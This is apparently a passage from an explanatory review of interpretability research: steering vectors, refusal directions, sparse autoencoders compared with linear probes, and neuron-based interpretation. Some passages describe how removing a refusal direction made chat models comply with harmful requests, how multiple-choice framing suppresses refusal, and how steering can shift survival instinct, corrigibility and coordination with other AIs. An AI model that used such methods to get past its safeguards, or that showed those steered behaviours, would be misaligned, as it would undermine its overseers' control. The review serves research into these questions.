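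Turner and colleagues selected the examples they showed. For each one, they generated three completions and printed the pair they found most compelling, and they dropped one of their twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive. They disclosed all this and included a table of failures, in which "Love" without "Hate" left the model as insulting as before. In a later version of the paper, they tried the examples on Llama-1-13B. Several worked, but the anger vector and one meant to make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome both failed.

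In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged over many contrast pairs to reduce noise. They tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions to the chatbot. The table shows the average probability the larger model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, over 50 new questions.

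| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

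The vector beat the system prompt on four behaviours and lost on three. Adding it to the system prompt helped on five. On sycophancy it moved the average slightly in the wrong direction. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts but acknowledged that more effort might have found better ones. They counted this in favour of steering, which doesn't require a search for a good prompt, though it does require a search for a layer and a strength.

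Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model, training its weights further on the same questions. GPT-4 then rated how strongly the model's free-form answers showed each behaviour. Fine-tuning alone scored higher than steering alone on five of the seven behaviours, even though they had not optimised the training settings.

Panickssery and colleagues tested for side effects using general-knowledge questions with two options. The unsteered model gave the right option an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models gave it between 0.57 and 0.65. They considered these changes insignificant, but guessing would give 0.5, so a fall to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's lead over guessing. The fall to 0.57 happened when they subtracted the hallucination vector, as someone hoping for a more truthful model would do.

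### When a third of prompts go the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the same recipe on 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each prompt they measured

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋),

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other one. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line shows how well steering works, and a negative slope means that the vector does the opposite of what it should.

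Every dataset had some prompts with negative slopes. In several datasets nearly half of the prompts did. Averages can easily hide this, as six invented prompts show:

| Prompt | m without steering | m with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1 |

The average m rises from 0 to 1, and the model now prefers the desired answer on four prompts instead of three. A report that gave only one or both of these numbers would describe a success and omit that m fell on a third of the prompts and that the model switched to the undesired answer on prompt 5. If the desired behaviour is refusing to help with weapons, the model would now help with a request it used to refuse.

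Testing more prompts doesn't solve the problem if the researcher still reports only the average. Suppose the changes are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of prompts with a change in the wrong direction is then Φ(−μ/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is about one third when μ is 0.43s. With 50 prompts, the standard error of the average is s/√50, or 0.14s, so the average is about three standard errors above zero and looks highly significant. With 500 prompts, it is more than nine standard errors above zero, even though the change is still in the wrong direction for about a third of the prompts.

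The share of prompts that move the wrong way can also make steering look worse than it is. Prompt 6 lost a point, but the model's answer didn't change. Someone who only needs the right answer should count the answers that switch in each direction.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to a bias toward particular answers. Some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or when it was B rather than A. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 because of the behaviour, but also favours "Yes" over "No" by 1. The change is then +1.5 on prompts where "Yes" is the desired answer and −0.5 where "No" is. With equal numbers of each, m falls on half of the prompts even though the average change is +0.5. Some of the real datasets had two such clusters of prompts. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the answers when building the vectors, so balancing is not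 enough to remove the bias. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

The researchers also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt includes instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. The behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is fairly encouraging, although a rank correlation only compares the order of the behaviours, and the effects were weaker on average on the altered prompts. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

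### Which behaviours can be steered

The same behaviours were largely easy to steer in both Llama and Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated which properties of a dataset matter. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. Steering again had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

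"Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models" tested seven formats for the examples, some with instructions and some with sample answers. The vectors from every format worked on average, and no format was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is almost at right angles. So, as with the 20 directions CCS found, an effective vector is poor evidence that a behaviour has one particular direction.

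The best sign that steering would work was agreement between the examples. For each pair, Braun and colleagues took the difference h₊ − h₋ and calculated its cosine similarity with the average difference v. Every similarity is 1 if all the differences point the same way, but only 1/√250, or about 0.06, if there are 250 differences of equal length, all at right angles to one another. In the second case, v represents none of the pairs well. Steering had larger effects on datasets with more agreement and moved fewer of their prompts the wrong way. It was also more likely to succeed when the h₊ and h₋ activations formed two well-separated groups along v.

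These measures need only the activations already recorded to build the vector. They add little when the test is a set of multiple-choice questions, since trying the vector is just as easy. They could save work when someone has to read and judge long answers, but Braun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions on a single model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) later found that simple measures of separation correlate with success across several model families, even after controlling for the main confounders. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports a statistically significant correlation for agreement too.

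### Thirty-six models

Two chat models are a small sample. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It studied methods related to, but different from, the vectors described so far, so its results apply only indirectly to contrastive steering.

One of these relatives, the function vector, is meant to replace examples in a prompt. A researcher shows the model ten examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most, and adds the result to a prompt that contains no examples. Da Silva and colleagues counted a success when the model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with five examples in its prompt. With the original settings, function vectors succeeded in 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers,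 strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%, but the search inflates the figure because it picks the best setting for each combination after the fact. Task vectors, which overwrite the activations at one layer instead of adding to them, succeeded in 35% of combinations, although they worked decently on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which tries to make a model more factual by comparing the predictions of its last layer with those of an earlier one. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama model from 26% to 32%. The original study had reported results only for that family. Of the nine other models they tried, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

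Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern. For now, anyone who wants to use such a method on a new model has to test it on that model.

### Steering against a plain prompt

Anyone who can steer a chat model can also prompt it. The benchmark AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares many ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and the methods that intervene on activations did worse. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had also found that simpler alternatives such as prompting did better than interventions based on probes, sparse autoencoders and two methods that translate activations into words. The interventions worked on some features and models but not others, and they often made the text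 less coherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the AxBench ranking in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders, whose features can also serve as steering vectors. Using features they selected and labelled with supervision, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Their rebuttal is partial, as they say themselves, because prompting had scored higher than fine-tuning on the benchmark.

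*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate prompting by reproducing the change in activations that an instruction causes. For sycophancy in one small Llama model, the vectors trained at a single layer were almost at right angles to those trained across all layers. This is another reason not to treat a vector as the model's concept of sycophancy.

The comparison with prompting matters most to people who want to control a model's behavior. Steering still has some practical advantages, since it takes up no space in the prompt and its strength can vary continuously. Its value for interpretability is a separate question, because an instruction to refuse may work better than a refusal vector but doesn't reveal anything about how the model produces refusals.

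### What a reader could have checked in 2023

The checks that exposed these weaknesses all existed when the first papers came out, and the inventors had run most of them. Turner and colleagues compared their vectors with random vectors and with a prompt, and measured side effects. Panickssery and colleagues used much better prompts, though their two models were from the same family.

Some of the checks were too easy to pass because they compared the steering vector with a one-word prompt or a random vector. A random vector in GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions will rarely have much to do with weddings or anger. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a harder control, a vector built from the same source by the same procedure but with randomised signs. Beating that control is better evidence that a steering vector works because of the concept it supposedly represents.

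The most important omission was a plot of the effect on each prompt. Panickssery and colleagues must have had the numbers for this, since they averaged the probabilities over 50 questions. They also published their code, and building a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card, so a sceptical reader could have made the plot within a day or so. Apart from the sycophancy result, the published averages gave little warning. A reader in December 2023 could reasonably have predicted that some behaviours would be hard to steer, but could hardly have predicted that steering would have the opposite of the intended effect on a third of all prompts.

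### Refusal

Refusal is the best-known success. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find a refusal vector r by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Adding r made chat models refuse harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues instead removed this direction at every layer and token, using the same formula as in amnesic probing, the models complied with many of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had previously refused. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because adding and removing the direction have opposite effects, and those effects appear in what the models write.

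*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that adding a fixed vector doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If one prompt starts at 0 along the refusal direction and another at 3, adding 2 moves them to 2 and 5, which may be too little for the first and too much for the second. First bringing both prompts to a common starting value avoids this problem.

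The claim that refusal has a single direction has also weakened. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks the ability or information to help. Each kind had its own direction. But steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the practical result from 2024 largely holds. The directions seem to share a common core, plus features that affect the style of the refusal.

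Researchers still use the refusal direction as a research tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) investigates why models that would refuse a dangerous question may answer it when they have to pick a letter. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method doesn't work everywhere, so the study sensibly checks first that adding and removing the direction changes refusals as expected in these models, on both multiple-choice and open questions.

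Reliable control is further off. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. This side effect is more serious than clumsy text, and a test of factual knowledge, like those in the first papers, would probably miss it. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes broader tests, including varying the strength of the intervention, reversing its direction, measuring changes in behaviour that should have stayed the same, and reusing the intervention on new inputs. As of late 2026, a steering vector that passes such tests on one model and behaviour is a useful tool there, but a good average score on another model or behaviour is little reason to expect it to pass.

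## Sparse autoencoders and comparison with simpler methods

Researchers have to choose a concept before they build a probe or a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find a network's concepts without anyone choosing them first. It is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Between 2023 and 2025, SAEs probably took up more of the field's effort than any other method. In early 2025, two groups compared SAEs with ordinary probes on practical tasks, and the probes performed better.

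### How an SAE learns its features

Neurons, the individual units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference when few concepts are present at once.

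An SAE tries to recover these directions. For an activation vector x, it computes how active each feature i is, then adds up the features' directions dᵢ to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would lower it without changing the reconstruction.

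Suppose there is a single feature and x is a times its direction, which has length 1. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets weak features to 0, as intended, but it also shrinks strong ones by λ/2. Newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size. TopK, for example, keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to 0.

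The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so researchers have to interpret features separately. They read the texts that activate a feature most, or have a language model write a description and then test whether that description predicts when the feature is active.

SAEs appealed to safety researchers because they might reveal things that nobody had thought to look for. According to Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, many people hoped for "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Researchers were willing to use a lot of computation to pursue this. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

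### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known SAE result comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Earlier in May, Stephen Casper, who led the trojan tests of saliency maps, had published predictions about such a paper.

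One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not to typos in English prose. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for code that had no bug.

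These experiments are good evidence that some features are meaningful and influence the output, but weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

The study did compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features received higher automated scores for interpretability. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also took the examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones to get a direction. They could not interpret these directions, most of which failed to steer the model. But this was a weak version of the competing method, because it used only a few examples, while steering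 researchers often average over hundreds of contrast pairs.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their features with other steering methods. They also did not compare them with prompting, although a prompt could have made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge too. Prompting later beat SAE steering on the benchmark AxBench.

### "Absolutely something!"

Researchers can judge SAEs by how well they perform on practical tasks, without knowing which concepts a model uses. In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels spent a two-week research sprint testing whether SAEs make better probes. They posted the results as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

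To build an SAE probe, they found the 100 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on only those. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be more reliable when examples are scarce or labels are wrong. They collected more than 60 datasets and compared the SAE probe with the best of five ordinary methods. The SAE probe did better in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. After they flipped 30% of the training labels, it beat logistic regression, the standard linear probe, on about 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

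A win rate like this is weak evidence, because someone choosing a probe doesn't know in advance where it will win. Suppose an SAE probe and an ordinary probe are equally good, and chance moves each one's measured AUROC by a standard deviation of σ. Each will win about half the time. If the researcher always reports the better one, and the errors are independent, the expected score is too high by

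σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

With 300 test examples, σ might be about 0.02, so adding a second probe that is no better than the first would seem to raise AUROC by 0.011. The actual bias would be smaller because both probes are tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, dealt with this by choosing the method on validation data kept separate from the test data. They first chose the best of the ordinary methods and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the options, chose again and recorded the change in test score. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. Each method is an arrow, and the comparison measures how much adding one helps a researcher who must choose before seeing the test results.

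When SAE probes were added to the available methods, they were chosen on 14 of 113 datasets with plenty of balanced data, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement in any of the settings tried with scarce data or unbalanced classes. Wrong labels would also affect the validation data, so for that case the researchers compared one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. On eight datasets whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

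Stronger baselines also removed the apparent advantage of SAEs in two other cases. In one, researchers had used SAE features to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts: the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suggested running the logistic regression probe on ordinary text to see which tokens it scored highest. They were mostly punctuation, so the probe would have revealed the flaw too.

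The other success involved combining information from all the tokens in a text. Taking each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. But they were competing with ordinary probes that saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that computes

Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ = softmaxₜ(q·xₜ),

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector q learns which tokens matter, and v learns what to read from them. With this probe among the options, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, but its baseline took the highest value of each activation dimension separately, which works poorly.

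Subhash and Josh write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative results more credible. They also updated their first post with a note that the results had become "substantially more negative".

Some of the evidence for SAEs held up. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that marked ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset with many wrong labels. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the feature classified them considerably more accurately. Using the SAE was also faster, because a public website already described its features.

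### Harmful intent and unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on one safety-relevant task, recognising when a user wants help causing harm. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent.

They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character who ignores the rules. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The key test used 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks not seen in training and new harmless variations, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

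The team expected SAE probes to do no better than ordinary probes on familiar data but thought they might do better on the new prompts. If the SAE features matched the concepts the model uses, a probe with only a few features should rely on the important ones, such as danger or violence. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it has more ways to fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

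The ordinary linear probe generalized better than the probes on SAE features. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of on the activations x. AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The SAE had apparently discarded information that helps a probe generalise, and testing only on familiar data would not have revealed the loss.

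The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could barely improve on it, though nobody knew that beforehand. The SAEs had also helped the ordinary probe. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. They think they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

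Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They wrote that the probing results were disheartening but not enough to justify this decision alone. They also based it on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, failures of SAEs at steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and a shortage of convincing successes. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

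They were less sure what the failure meant. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAE may have missed the concepts that matter. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using current SAEs as detectors than against the idea that networks have features.

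### SAEs with random parts

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations and how easily their features could be described. Both measures can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features detect particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable features do all the reconstruction. The average feature would look very interpretable, but the descriptions would explain almost none of the activations.

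In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-network test by training SAEs on networks with random weights. The features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. The likely reason, as with probes on a random BERT, is that networks with random weights still represent different words differently. An interpretable feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the concept.

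In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation vector by summing about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the right number of features and the right sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

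When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

A high score for reconstruction can go with so few correct features because common features dominate the data. The researchers drew each feature's probability p of being active so that log₁₀ p was spread evenly between −5.5 and −1.2. The most common 8% of features then have log₁₀ p above about −1.54, and their share of all activations is roughly

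(10⁻¹·² − 10⁻¹·⁵⁴) / (10⁻¹·² − 10⁻⁵·⁵) ≈ 0.54.

An SAE that found only these features could explain about half the variance and could approximate some of the rest by combining wrong directions.

In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. So the problem was solvable, and the failure was due to particular designs rather than to SAEs in general.

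On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the directions dᵢ at random values and trained only the rest. Another fixed the encoder vectors wᵢ, which largely determine when each feature is active. The mildest version let the directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

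The table gives the variance explained by one SAE design and the causal editing score of another. In the editing test, researchers replace feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Causal-editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
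| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version whose directions stayed near their starting points also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. When a probe could use only one feature, random and learned directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

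Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this holds mainly for the mildest baseline, which is not very random and can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about ±0.02. The baselines with truly random parts did much worse at reconstruction and clearly worse at editing, so training does matter. Still, good standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found a network's real features. The researchers present the study as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

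### What probing tests leave out

Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not really a test of what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better. A DeepMind researcher replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

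A commenter on the same post suggested that a model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the human labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept correctly would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would be a fairer test of whether SAEs describe the model, though someone building a misuse detector would still want the method that matches the human labels.

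Marks sees more promise in cases where people know what is wrong but lack the data to correct it. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but thinks the argument still applies to harder cases without such a shortcut.

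SAEs had also looked useful for auditing, in which researchers search a model for a deliberately hidden flaw, but searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good baseline. That baseline requires access to the training data, which outside auditors may not have. Discovery remains the best-supported use of SAEs, mainly because they make unexpected patterns easy to notice. They can suggest hypotheses, but researchers still have to test each one by other means.

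One of AxBench's creators, who had called the field's convergence on SAEs premature in August 2024, denies that the setbacks leave interpretability in worse shape than other fields of AI. The researcher argues that people in interpretability just worry more openly about their methods. When reports appeared that some breakthroughs in post-training, the later stages of training a language model, came from contaminated data, researchers in that field carried on without declaring a crisis. The researcher also considers the sudden turn against SAEs as irrational as the earlier rush towards them. This is a reasonable defence of the field, but not a reason to choose SAEs over other methods.

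### The neurons that were there all along

A network's own neurons can be studied instead of an SAE's features, and they need no extra training. Templeton and colleagues had compared the two, and a 2024 study cited by Kantamneni and colleagues had found that neurons separated geographic facts better than SAE features did in GPT-2 small. But most researchers regarded neurons as too muddled to study directly.

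In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the image model that convinced many of them of superposition. Cammarata had also believed in superposition, but now blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for the model's confusing neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

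The standard way to interpret a neuron is to look at what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, instead looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John). It adds "John" to the output in both cases, although the topics that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

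This makes the 2024 comparison look less fair to neurons. Templeton and colleagues scored both neurons and features by how well a description predicted when they were active, and the "John" neuron would probably score poorly. The later results with random networks also show that SAE features can easily score well on this measure.

Neurons also do well on sparsity, the property that SAEs were designed to provide. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting experiments for Cammarata's essay. In one, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token, and the model's prediction loss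 rose by just 2.9%.

That figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation with that many parts may be too long to use.

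Researchers had therefore tried neurons as a baseline but under-tested them, mostly because the usual test looked only at their inputs. This doesn't show that neurons are the right units. Class-selective neurons also looked promising once, and the new claims are only weeks old. Those claims need the checks that SAEs received late, including tests on random networks and practical tasks. The 113 probing datasets would be a good place to start, since a probe on a few neurons requires no dictionary and takes little computation to train.

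## Research taste and the forecasts researchers have put on record

Anyone deciding whether to spend 2027 studying neurons has to choose before most of the checks on them are in. People faced the same choice with CCS in late 2022 and with sparse autoencoders in 2023. They decide largely by what they call research taste, which experienced researchers supposedly have more of. If taste works, people who have it should be able to predict which methods will disappoint. A few researchers have recorded predictions with dates and probabilities, so we can test whether they do.

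### Two projects a year

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on harmful intent, published an account of research taste in 2025. He uses the term for the judgment that guides any research decision without an obvious right answer, including which project to choose, whether an odd result is worth pursuing, and whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations.

Research taste is partly intuition, the gut feeling that an idea is promising or an explanation too neat. Behind that is a conceptual framework, meaning explicit knowledge of how transformers work and what each technique can show, which a researcher can use to overrule a gut feeling. Taste also requires a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have tried, and conviction, which keeps people going through early setbacks. Nanda is wary of conviction because people generally feel sure of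 their ideas long before their intuitions are good.

He compares learning taste to training a network, which starts out bad and improves with examples. For a researcher, each example is a decision whose outcome they get to see. Someone who designs an experiment on a refusal vector in the morning may have the result by evening, and can usually tell whether the design was good. Judging the choice of a project takes months or years, because the researcher has to wait for all of its experiments and then perhaps for other people to try the result. By then it is hard to tell a bad choice from bad luck or poor execution.

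Suppose a researcher's decisions turn out well 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Over n coin flips, the success rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so 60% is two standard errors above chance when n is 100. Making 100 decisions takes about five months at one experiment per working day, but fifty years at two projects a year.

So people have to learn project choice mostly from others. Nanda advises them to guess a mentor's answer before asking for it, to predict a paper's results before reading them, and to write down why they expect a project to work. He also warns that published papers are a biased sample, since failures often go unpublished. He says his recommendations have a decent hit rate but gives no number. The difference in feedback is one reason to believe the title of his March 2025 essay, *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*.

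### Intuition without a scoreboard

Fast feedback improves research taste only if it is accurate. Someone who judges saliency maps by eye gets feedback in seconds, but after a thousand maps will have learned to prefer crisp outlines, whether or not the maps accurately explain the model.

The researcher Zach Furman argues that interpretability is especially exposed to this problem because it lacks an accepted benchmark and its researchers took their habits from mainstream machine learning, where weak statistics do less harm. He counts saliency maps, the study of individual neurons and SAEs among the methods that surged and then stalled, though he grants that the last two may still have some use. He worries about negative progress, in which researchers spend so much time debunking earlier results that they have little left for building on them.

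His main example is a study that applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The researchers disabled parts of the chip and looked at what each part responded to, as they would with a brain, but the plausible explanations they came up with missed how the chip works.

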